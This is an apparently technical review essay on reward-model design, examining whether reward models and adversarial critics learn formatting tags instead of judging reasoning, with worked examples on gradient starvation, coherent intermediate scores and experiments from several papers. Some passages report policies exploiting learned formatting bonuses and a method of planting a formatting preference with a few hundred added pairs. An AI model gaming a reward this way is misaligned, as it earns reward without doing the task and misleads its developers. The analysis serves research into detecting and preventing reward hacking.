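In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) found that the intermediate scores of ordinary reward models mean little. Nikulkov trained models of several sizes on a public set of preference pairs, then used them to score only the first half of each response. Most of the models gave the higher score to the half from the preferred response 48% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. On complete responses, the same models were right 84% to 93% of the time. The two largest models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached 60% at the halfway point, so the paper's description of these scores as "noise"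 is a little too strong for them.

### Temporally coherent reward modelling

Nikulkov's remedy is to make every intermediate score a prediction of the final one:

$$s_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s_T \mid x, y_{1:k}\,\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average final score over the ways the response might continue. Training adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. Lookahead consistency penalises the squared distance between each intermediate score and the final score, and smoothness penalises the squared distance between each score and the next. Squared distance is the right choice because predicting the average minimises it. If a beginning leads to a final score of 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, predicting 2 gives an average squared error of 4, and predicting 3 gives 5.

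Both penalties treat the later score as a fixed target during training, so they move the earlier score towards the later one but not the later one back. Nikulkov writes that letting the target move damages final accuracy sooner. The paper's tables suggest the opposite. At a lookahead weight of 1, accuracy was 72.8% with fixed targets and 83.8% with moving ones. The main experiments used much smaller weights, 0.01 for lookahead and 0.1 for smoothness, which hardly reduced final accuracy.

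With these penalties, accuracy on half-responses rose to 88.9% in the largest model, and from 51.1% to 84.7% in an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. Accuracy on complete responses stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary models. The gain was uneven, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached only 57.6% on half-responses. The new scores also respond to single errors. When a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

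A model could reach high accuracy on half a response by recognizing a telltale style in the first few lines, so that accuracy doesn't prove it has judged the reasoning. ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the errors in mathematical solutions, is more informative. The Llama-based model scored 44.9 on ProcessBench after training on mathematics with labels for final answers only, slightly above the 43.2 of the best comparable implicit reward model. When Nikulkov trained it on the general preference data instead, it scored 23.7. A much larger model trained with step labels scored 78.3.

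PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, normally trains a separate value model to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. A coherent reward model already makes that prediction, and using one frozen model for both jobs cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. In a variant with a small trainable add-on for the value predictions, a judge model preferred the resulting policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 34.3%, a statistical tie. On RewardBench 2, a standard test suite for reward models, the coherent version scored about a point higher than the ordinary one at 32 billion parameters and about a point lower at 14 billion.

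### Would coherent scores remove the hidden mass?

Nikulkov's experiments did not involve tags, but the 2-versus-5 example shows how the constraint would affect a tag's reward. If half of the training responses are correct and all have the closing tag, the final scores are 7 and 5, so a coherent model starts at their average, 6. The score rises to 7 after correct reasoning or falls to 5 after wrong reasoning. The closing tag does not change the score, because it was certain to appear and the prediction already included its 5 points.

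The heat map would now show no reward on the closing tag. The 5 points would appear on the first token instead, because that token receives the entire starting score. If the first token were an opening tag, it would look extremely valuable only because it came first. The final scores could still be exactly those in the table, with 2 for a correct untagged response and 5 for a wrong tagged one. In this case, the constraint would make the hidden reward harder to see.

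The constraint would reveal a bonus for the tag if the tag were unpredictable. Suppose half of the responses have the tag, regardless of their quality, and the model has learned a bonus of 5 from labels that favour tags. Just before the tag may appear, the prediction includes half the bonus. The score then rises by 2.5 if the tag appears and drops by 2.5 if it doesn't, whether the reasoning is correct or wrong. If the tag were instead only a readout position, where the model outputs its judgement of the reasoning, the constraint would push the model to change its score as soon as the reasoning went wrong, and the score would change little at the tag.

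A coherent model learns to give 7 to a response that has finished its correct reasoning but has not yet reached the closing tag. It might give the same score to a response that ends there, which would then outscore the wrong tagged response. The constraint does not require this, because no training response ends there, and the end-of-text marker can still change the score a great deal. Nikulkov found large jumps at that marker even in coherent models and considers them reasonable, since the response might still add something right or wrong until the marker appears. The intermediate scores are also only approximate averages over continuations like those in the training data.

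*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) gives an unfinished response the score of its best possible completion instead of the average one. That score would again count the closing tag before it appears, so adding the tag would not change the score. The prefix comparisons that Rashid and colleagues use put more pressure on the bonus. They compare responses at the same length, when one has often closed its reasoning and the other has not. If correct reasoning without its closing tag scores 2 and wrong reasoning with it scores 5, the margin is −3 and the loss is 3.05, so training would lower the bonus, though not necessarily to zero. If wrong solutions tend to run longer, an early closing tag predicts a correct solution, and keeping part of the bonus would help reduce the loss.

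## Why training favours the tag over the reasoning

Even if a tag is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, a reward model could still learn to judge the reasoning and ignore the tag. The argument that it will tend to learn the tag has four premises:

1. The tag predicts the label.
2. The tag is easier to detect than correct reasoning.
3. Once the tag separates most pairs, little gradient is left for learning anything else.
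4. Nothing in the loss penalises the use of the tag.

Each of them holds in some datasets and fails in others.

### How well formatting predicts the label

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting patterns in several preference datasets. One contains about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. In that dataset, 18.5% of the preferred responses and 15.8% of the others contained exclamation marks. If exclamation marks occur independently in the two responses of a pair, people preferred the response with exclamation marks about 55% of the time when only one had them. This is a weak cue, and in some datasets exclamation marks are less common in the preferred responses.

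Tags can predict the label much better than the reasoning can, because they depend on which model wrote the response. If the chosen responses come from a reasoning model that always writes tags and the rejected ones from an older model that never does, the tag identifies the chosen response in every pair. A critic trained to distinguish expert text from a policy's own text may learn an equally reliable cue.

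A reward model can also learn to predict many labels without seeing how the responses end. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off every response in three preference datasets after a fixed share of its tokens, trained small reward models on what remained, and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. With one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% after training on complete responses, 76.4% after training on the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% after training on the first quarter. Cutting the responses in half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2% with the second dataset and lowered it from 73.9% to 73.3% with the third.

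The experiment shows that the later text added little to what the models learned, but it can't separate artifacts, such as stock openings, from real content in the early text. The first sentence of a response often contains the answer. In the paper's illustration, one response opens by stating that 9.9 is greater than 9.11 and the other opens by stating the reverse. Cutting both responses to the same percentage also preserves which was longer.

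### Tags are easier to detect than errors

A model can detect a closing tag by recognising one fixed string, but to detect a mistake in a calculation it has to follow the calculation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use "predictivity" for how reliably a feature indicates the label and "availability" for how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data in which one feature matched the label 90% of the time and another only 85%, but gave the less reliable feature 64 times the amplitude of the other. Networks relied on the less reliable feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more. A standard image classifier also favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the colour of the smaller one was the better predictor.

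*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its predictivity, meaning its correlation with the true label.

Much the same tendency has an older name, simplicity bias, which means that standard training tends to find simple models. Researchers had used it to explain why neural networks work so well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that it can also do harm. They made images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so that either half was enough to classify the image. After training, shuffling the digits among the images reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference. In artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even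 when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the more complex features allowed 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

Reward models differ from these networks because they start from a language model that already represents a great deal about text. For a model with a scalar head, Razin and colleagues derive how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response with representation $\bar h$. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the change is

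$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \langle \bar h,\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. Suppose that the tag accounts for most of the difference between the two representations. The step then raises the score of almost any response with the tag. If the language model represents the difference between sound and flawed reasoning only faintly, that difference contributes little to the step. Stronger language models may represent it better, so how much easier the tag is to detect probably depends on the model. None of these experiments measured this for tags.

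### Implicit reward models and exact wording

Implicit reward models score a response by how much more probable training has made it. The formula for this score also depends on the exact tokens, because it compares every token of the new response with every token of the training pair. Matching tokens push the score in the expected direction, while different tokens can push it the opposite way, even if they mean the same thing. For example, raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a text leaves less probability for "certainly".

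Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. They assume single-token responses, fixed hidden representations and training data that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never occurred as responses in training, however long training lasts. The model with a scalar head can do better if the hidden representations are well organised.

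To test the idea on longer responses, they trained scalar-head and implicit reward models to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement over four of disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar-head models were still always right, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below chance means training had lowered the scores of the paraphrased agreements relative to the paraphrased disagreements.

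They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in both ways on two larger datasets: UltraFeedback, a general collection of responses rated by GPT-4, and RewardMATH, which covers mathematics. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
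| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics data | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The contrast is clearest in the mathematics models, but the implicit models did better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics and code. Changes of wording also affect scalar heads, since the general models lost almost 9 points on paraphrases and translations. A model that handles paraphrases well may still reward tags, because its hidden representation can encode whether a response is tagged. It might also reward other formatting with a similar representation, such as plain headings.

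### A worked example with two features

Suppose that a reward model has only two features, a tag $a$ and the quality of the content $c$, and scores each response as $R = w_a a + w_c c$. In 90% of pairs, only the chosen response has the tag, so the tag difference (chosen minus rejected) is +1. In the other 10%, only the rejected response has it, so the difference is −1. The content difference is always +0.2. Content therefore predicts the preference perfectly, but its differences are small.

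For a pair with margin $m$, gradient descent pushes each weight in proportion to

$$(1 - \sigma(m)) \times \text{feature difference}.$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ is the same for both weights. It equals 0.5 when both weights are zero, so the average pushes at the start of training are

$$\text{tag: } 0.5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.4, \qquad \text{content: } 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

The tag's weight initially grows four times as fast as the content weight. Once a pair's margin reaches 3, the common factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, which reduces the pair's effect on the content weight from 0.1 to about 0.01. The pair then contributes little to learning about content, even if its margin comes almost entirely from the tag.

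In the 10% of pairs where the tag is on the wrong response, the opposite happens. As the tag's weight grows, their margins become negative and the common factor rises towards 1. If the model could use only the tag, its weight would stop at $\log 9$, about 2.2, where the two groups of pairs balance. The push on the content weight would then be

$$0.2 \times (0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.036,$$

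or about a third of what it was at the start, and half of it would come from the exceptions. Without exceptions, the tag's weight would keep growing and the push on content would shrink towards zero.

After ten steps of training both weights at a learning rate of 1, the tag's weight is 1.65 and the content weight is 0.62. In a typical pair, the tag then contributes 1.65 to the margin and content contributes 0.12. The model ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, almost entirely because of the tag.

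### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a simple network that learns to recognise a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second, equally informative one. If a tenth of the examples have the second feature and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about examples with only the first, its confidence about an example with only the second is at most 72%. The proof requires strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

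They also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A network trained on these pictures classified other altered pictures perfectly, but its accuracy on unaltered ones was 43.2%, below chance. Whiskers and ears were visible throughout training, but brightness alone was enough to classify every training example.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect more generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a linear approximation of a network. It also notes that starvation can be useful when the dominant feature is the right one, because it keeps the network from fitting minor quirks of the training data.

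Both papers studied classifiers, but the mathematics also applies to reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the same loss the classifiers were trained with, except that $m$ is the margin between two responses instead of the score of one example. The experiments don't show whether learning the tags hinders learning the reasoning as much in a large pretrained model.

The worked example also leaves out the effect of nonlinearity, because it uses a linear model with two features. In that model, the tag leads because it differs more between responses, and the lead is temporary. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that adding one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear preference for the more available feature.

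### What the loss penalises

The loss penalises the reward model for relying on the tag in every pair where the rejected response has it, so the premise that nothing penalises the tag is too strong. In the worked example, these pairs stop the tag's weight from growing without limit. The premise does hold if the tag is always on the chosen response, because then there are no such pairs.

A general penalty on large weights, which developers may add to make the model simpler and more reliable, can increase the model's reliance on the tag. In the example, producing a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the tag alone or 5 on content alone, so using the tag incurs a smaller penalty.

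### Would longer training find the reasoning?

The most serious objection to the argument is that the starved feature still gets some gradient. In the worked example, a model that uses only the tag can't bring the loss below 0.33, while one that uses content can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Training by gradient descent should therefore produce a model that uses content eventually. A known theorem, which Razin and colleagues use in their proof, supports the objection. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, the weights end up pointing in the direction with the widest margin, which in the example gives the tag no weight.

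But it takes a long time. At a learning rate of 1, the model needs about 250 steps before content outweighs the tag in the exceptional pairs. Until then, accuracy stays at 90% and training appears to have levelled off. Even after those 250 steps, the tag's weight is still about 1.4, and it shrinks only relative to the content weight, which grows ever more slowly. In the network that Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed, the output grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time.

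Developers usually train reward models for only one or two passes (epochs) through the data. Zhang and colleagues used one epoch of at most about 72,000 UltraFeedback pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 560 updates. This number isn't comparable to the 250 steps in the example, because the learning rates and models are so different. But the model saw each pair only once, which leaves little time for a feature that emerges late. More time doesn't always help. In a simple two-dimensional task in *Gradient Starvation*, neither longer training nor several common changes to the training method made the network use the neglected feature.

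A stronger reply to the objection is that labels are noisy. Suppose the content difference agrees with the label in only 80% of pairs, and its errors are independent of the tag's. The best possible weights are then $\log 9$, about 2.2, for the tag and $\log 4$, about 1.4, for a content difference. Unlimited training would converge to these weights, so a response with better content but no tag would still lose by 0.8 points to a worse one with the tag. Labels this noisy are realistic, given how often InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another.

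In an experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, a network was trained to sort handwritten digits into low and high, using images whose colours matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. After 1,000 epochs, its accuracy was 23.7% on images where the colours usually matched the wrong label. Because 25% of the training labels were random errors, colour predicted the labels better than the digit's shape did, and even an ideal learner would have followed the colour. The paper instead attributes the low accuracy to gradient starvation.

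### Planting a preference for formatting

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data a reward model needs to pick up a formatting cue. They removed the pairs with bold text or lists from their UltraFeedback data and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. They trained other models on the same data plus a few pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was labelled as preferred. They then tested every model on 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting, where an unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

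| Added pairs, as a share of the baseline data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest of these additions was at most about 500 pairs, but the design favoured the cue. The added pairs differed only in formatting, so the model could reduce its loss on them only by learning to score formatting. The rest of the data contained no counterexamples. The test pairs also differed only in formatting, so even a tiny bonus for bold text was enough to decide the result. The 88% figure shows that the model consistently scored bold text higher, but not that this bonus would outweigh a mistake in the reasoning.

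The result also shows that a reward model can learn a formatting bonus without gradient starvation. More than 99% of the training pairs had no bold text, so the bonus could not have reduced the gradient from them. Gradient starvation explains why a model might fail to learn about reasoning, but a model can have a small formatting bonus and still judge content well.

Even so, policies exploited the bonus. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to select the best and worst, and trained the language model on those pairs with direct preference optimization. They did this with four reward models, and all four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than the starting model. This happened even with the baseline reward model, whose training data contained no pairs with those patterns. When they repeated the procedure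 in rounds, scoring fresh responses from the updated policy each time, the first 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as 60,000 had in a single round. Later rounds increased the bias further.

### How strong the correlation has to be

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a cue, but they studied a policy rather than a reward model. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They added to the factual questions an instruction to put the final answer in answer tags, then measured how much the same instruction increased web searches on mathematics problems, where searching is useless.

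| Share of training questions with the instruction that were factual | Increase in needless searches, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The shortcut largely vanished below 80%. A model trained without the instruction showed an increase of 1.5 points, so the last three figures are probably noise. Each row comes from a single training run, and the researchers leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues and larger training sets. A strong correlation wasn't always enough. When the researchers attached code-like cues to the mathematics problems instead, the cues rarely led the model to use code needlessly on factual questions. The model had barely improved at mathematics during training, and the researchers suspect that it has to become good at using a tool before a cue can trigger its use.

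The 80% threshold refers to how reliable the cue is when it appears, not how often it appears. In the formatting experiment, less than 1% of the data was enough, but the added bold text was completely reliable whenever it appeared, so the two results are consistent.

There is also no reason to expect the same threshold in reward models. In the two-feature example, if the tag is the only feature used and appears on the chosen response in a share $p$ of the pairs, its best weight is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The weight is 2.2 at 90%, 1.4 at 80%, 0.8 at 70% and 0.4 at 60%. It declines smoothly and reaches zero only at 50%, so a reward model could still give tags a smaller bonus at correlations where the policy's shortcut had disappeared.

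## Rewards learned by telling expert reasoning from the model's own

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a critic to distinguish expert solutions from the policy's own, so it needs expert solutions but no human preferences. It labels each response by who wrote it, and formatting tags can predict that label perfectly.

### How the method works

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from expert behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The adversarial version trains two models against each other. With language models, each round has four steps:

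1. The policy writes solutions to problems for which an expert solution exists. Researchers call a written solution, including its reasoning, a trace.
2. The critic trains on both sets of traces and learns to output $D(y)$, the probability that trace $y$ came from the expert.
3. The log-odds of that probability become the reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more of it.

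The next round uses fresh policy traces, so the critic keeps training against the current policy. In symbols, the critic maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(y))], \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{D(y)}{1-D(y)}.$$

A trace with a 90% chance of being the expert's gets a reward of $\log 9$, about 2.2. A trace at 50% gets zero, and one at 10% gets about −2.2.

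If the expert writes a trace $y$ with probability $p_E(y)$ and the policy writes it with probability $p_\pi(y)$, the best possible critic outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_\pi)$. Its reward is therefore $\log(p_E/p_\pi)$, which is high for whatever the expert writes more often than the policy does. If the policy matched the expert exactly, the reward would be zero everywhere.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to GAIL and AIRL, two methods from 2016 and 2017 for control tasks. Robotics researchers later encountered the approach's main weakness. A critic that works from camera images can recognise the expert's recordings by the lighting or the background, and its reward is then useless for learning the task.

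### The best possible critic rewards tags

Suppose the expert uses tags in 99% of traces and the policy in 20%. The expert's reasoning is correct 95% of the time and the policy's 50%, with or without tags. The best possible critic then gives these rewards:

| | Correct reasoning | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| Untagged | −3.74 | −6.68 |

An incorrect trace with formatting tags scores about 3 points higher than a correct trace without them. The critic is doing what it was trained to do, because tags are strong evidence that the expert wrote the trace. Simplicity bias and gradient starvation could make the problem worse, but it would exist without them. It comes from the labels, which mark who wrote a trace instead of whether its reasoning is correct. The labels also count every correct solution by the policy as a negative example.

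The alternating updates can correct this. Once the policy also uses tags in 99% of its traces, a retrained critic gains nothing from them, and only the reasoning separates the two groups. Bou and colleagues hope for this effect, arguing that as the policy copies superficial features, those features stop being informative and the critic has to find deeper ones. This requires a policy that can copy the feature and a critic that can find the next one, which may be length, a recurring phrase or a way of writing fractions. Also, when nearly every current trace has tags, those traces hardly constrain the score of an untagged one.

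Giving every token a reward does not solve the problem if the training copies one label onto all of them, 1 for the expert's and 0 for the policy's. As with the token classifier, this is still whole-response supervision. At token $t$, the best possible critic can only estimate the source from the text so far:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_E(y_{1:t})}{p_\pi(y_{1:t})}$$

If the opening tag adds 1.60 to this sum of evidence, that 1.60 stays in the sum at every later token. In a 100-token trace, a heat map would show about 1% of the bonus on the tag and the rest on the reasoning, although the tag caused all of it. A low share of reward on the tags therefore would not rule out that the model is rewarding formatting.

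### Dense rewards on school mathematics

In *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) applied the method to GSM8K. They trained policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters with much smaller critics that gave each token a reward. The expert solutions were formatted with reasoning and answer tags. To make the critic less dependent on surface form, they also trained it on corrupted copies of expert and policy traces. They flipped the sign of an operation, changed a number slightly or swapped the final answer with an earlier intermediate result, and labelled the copies as non-expert.

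The first version of the paper, from October 2025, compares the average reward on the answer tokens with correctness and with several checks of format. These are the correlations for the discounted reward, which also counts later tokens at a declining rate:

| Policy | Correctness | Tag count | Strict format | Answer is an integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
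| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Fanconi and colleagues conclude that the reward follows correctness more than structure. That holds for the two larger policies, but for the smaller Llama, the reward correlates as strongly with strict format as with correctness. Part of the correlation with format arises because the smaller Llama's correct responses also tended to be better formatted, with a correlation of 0.28. But after controlling for correctness with the standard partial correlation formula, the correlation between reward and format is still 0.31.

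The low correlations for the other policies are weaker evidence than they look, because a correlation depends on how much the format varies. If a tag bonus is as large as the standard deviation of the rest of the score, the correlation is 0.45 when half the responses have the tag, but only 0.10 when 99% of them do. A policy that has learned the format would therefore show a low correlation even if the reward model gave a large bonus for the tag.

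With the corrupted traces, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy solved 49% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 31% without them, and the reward's correlations with format fell. But ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions reached 55%, and reinforcement learning with checked answers reached 73%. The learned reward beat fine-tuning with only one of the four policies. Each policy update also included the expert's solution, so the learned reward's results may partly reflect imitation.

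The paper shows heat maps in which the reward turns negative at the first mistake and stays low up to the answer. It attributes the continued low reward to discounting, but its formula sums the discounted rewards from each token onward, which would carry a penalty back to earlier tokens rather than later ones. It is more likely that the reward stays low because the critic's representation of each later token includes the mistake.

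### Labels that depend on the answer

In a later version of the paper, which calls the method R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues argue that source labels lead the critic to learn style. They use answer-agreement labels instead, so a policy trace counts as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's. Corrupted expert traces count as bad.

An invented batch shows why both changes matter. It has 100 expert traces, all tagged, and 100 policy traces, half of them tagged. In each half, 60% of the traces reach the right answer. The last row adds a corrupted copy of each expert trace, with its tags intact.

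| Labels | Tagged traces labelled good | Untagged traces labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| By source | 100 of 150 (67%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| By answer agreement | 130 of 150 (87%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| By answer agreement, with corrupted copies | 130 of 250 (52%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

With answer agreement, untagged traces are no longer always labeled bad, but tags still predict a good label because expert traces are always tagged and correct. The corrupted copies remove this advantage because each has the same tags and almost the same wording as a good trace. In this batch, they even make tags weakly predict a bad label.

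Corrupted copies of expert traces also help the critic locate errors, even if training gives every token in a trace the same label. An expert trace and its corrupted copy are identical up to the changed digit, so the tokens before it are labeled 1 in one and 0 in the other. The critic therefore cannot tell the two apart until it reaches the digit. A closing tag after the digit may still get a low reward, but only because of the text before it.

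Fanconi and colleagues tested the changes on GSM8K with one model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. Over the stages of the ablation, AUROC, the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, rose from 62% to 77% and then to 85%. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 and then to 0.54. Its correlation with format, initially the stronger of the two, fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of labels, rather than the adversarial training itself, determines how much the critic depends on format. However, it comes from one small model and one dataset, and the figures don't measure how removing the tags changes a score.

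One measure, the critic's calibration error, worsened from 8 to 31 percentage points. This error is the average gap between the critic's predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct responses. The corrupted copies may be the cause, because they make bad traces more common in training than in the policy's real output. In the invented batch, they lower the share of good traces from 80% to 53%. Poor calibration does no harm when the critic only ranks responses to the same problem, but it would mislead anyone who accepted every response above a fixed score.

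The improvement also has a drawback. Because the labels depend on whether a policy's answer matches the expert's, they count bad reasoning as good if it reaches the right answer, as an outcome reward model's labels do. The corrupted copies partly compensate, since they can contain a wrong step before an unchanged answer, but they cover only a few artificial kinds of error. A critic could learn to notice when the two sides of an equation don't match without learning to judge whether the equation is relevant to the problem.

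### Sparse, interval and dense supervision

The later version compares three densities of supervision. Sparse supervision gives one reward for the whole trace, dense supervision gives one for every token, and interval supervision gives rewards at points in between. Denser supervision mostly did not produce better policies, as it should have if undetermined token rewards were the whole problem. Across three language models and three datasets (GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro and the medical questions of MedReason), Fanconi and colleagues report that sparse supervision trained the best policy in seven of nine settings, although the detailed results in their appendix support six. These comparisons do not include ordinary fine-tuning.

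They use the term reward-task decoupling for cases in which a policy can earn more of the learned reward without solving more problems. A token-level reward gives the policy more ways to do so, and one of them follows from the formula above when the log-odds are the token rewards. Each $r_t$ rates all the text so far, so the policy receives the bonus for a good opening again at every later token. With a discount of 0.9, a bonus of 1.60 adds up to about 16 over a long trace. Potential-based shaping would avoid this because it rewards only changes in the rating. Standardising rewards within a group of traces, as the first version did, removes the part of the bonus that all the traces share, but not the part that differs between them.

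A sparse reward can contain a tag bonus too. It simply pays it once.

No reward density was consistently best for choosing among finished answers. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from fine-tuned models and used each critic to select one. On MMLU-Pro, the sparse critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by 7.0 percentage points over a random choice, and the dense critic raised it by 0.5. With Llama 3.1 8B, the sparse critic lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and the dense critic raised it by 3.2. A majority vote did better than all three critics in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

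The denser critics were useful for locating errors within a trace, which a single score per trace cannot do. However, the test used the same kinds of corruption as the training. It shows that the critics can find a flipped sign or an altered number, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find a policy's natural mistakes, such as a sensible calculation that answers the wrong question.

### Comparing two answers

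Another way to weaken a cue is to have the critic compare the expert's answer with the policy's directly. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a relativistic critic, which reads both answers to the same question, reasons about them in writing, and then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the paper's mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy received 1 if the critic picked its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

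The tie option sets a minimum strength for a useful cue. A critic that is right with probability $p$ expects to earn $p$ by choosing, so it should declare a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. A slight difference in wording is therefore too weak a cue to justify choosing, but a critic still earns the full point from a feature that always identifies the expert's answer. Features that both answers share cannot affect the choice, and neither can tags around the reasoning, because the critic receives only final answers.

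Removing parts of the method on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy as follows:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for critic and policy | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic rates single answers | 36.9% |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the effects of the tie option and of the shared model could be due to chance. The replay buffer matters most for shortcuts. It stores all earlier policy answers and supplies half of the critic's training examples. Without it, the policy cycled through patterns that the critic had learned to reject and then forgotten, and training eventually collapsed. Training the critic only on the current policy's answers is therefore not enough to prevent a shortcut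 permanently.

The critic can still use other differences between the answers. In mathematics, the final answer is short and the critic's prompt asks which one is correct, so checking the calculation is a natural strategy. In the poetry experiments, the expert answers were published poems, and the critic has no comparable way to separate quality from the habits of published poets. Rewards oscillated during the poetry training. Cai and colleagues concede that the critic's preferences are hard to interpret, even with its written reasoning, and can change greatly during training.

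### A judge that receives only the answer

Bou and colleagues take the tags away from the critic, which they call the judge. A program first checks whether the response has the required format, typically reasoning tags followed by answer tags. A malformed response earns zero and never enters the judge's training data. From a valid response, the program extracts the answer $a$, and the judge receives only the question $x$ and that answer. The reward is

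$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid format}] \times D(x,a),$$

where $D$ is the judge's probability that the answer came from the reference set. The tags still affect the reward, but through a rule that the developers wrote and can inspect. For abstracts, the program also reduces all line breaks and repeated spaces to single spaces, which removes another trivial cue.

The answer to a four-digit multiplication problem is a single integer, which leaves almost no room for style. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 94.9%, about the same as the 93.8% from training with checked answers. Fine-tuning on the reference answers reached 0.5%. In a harder puzzle, which requires an arithmetic expression with a given value, policies averaged 0.72 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, 0.88 with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 0.86 with checked answers. Smaller judges levelled off or got worse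 during training. A judge must be able to recognise a wrong answer before it can stop relying on easier cues.

In this puzzle, the judge could still distinguish generated solutions from reference solutions late in training. Bou and colleagues suggest this is partly because many different expressions are correct. A judge trained on source labels can penalise a correct expression merely because it differs from the reference solutions.

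The judge does not receive the reasoning either. This prevents the model from earning reward through reasoning tags, but it also means the reasoning is not judged directly, so a lucky guess after nonsense earns as much as a careful derivation. R-AIRL does give its critic the reasoning, but has to use corrupted traces to make the critic attend to it.

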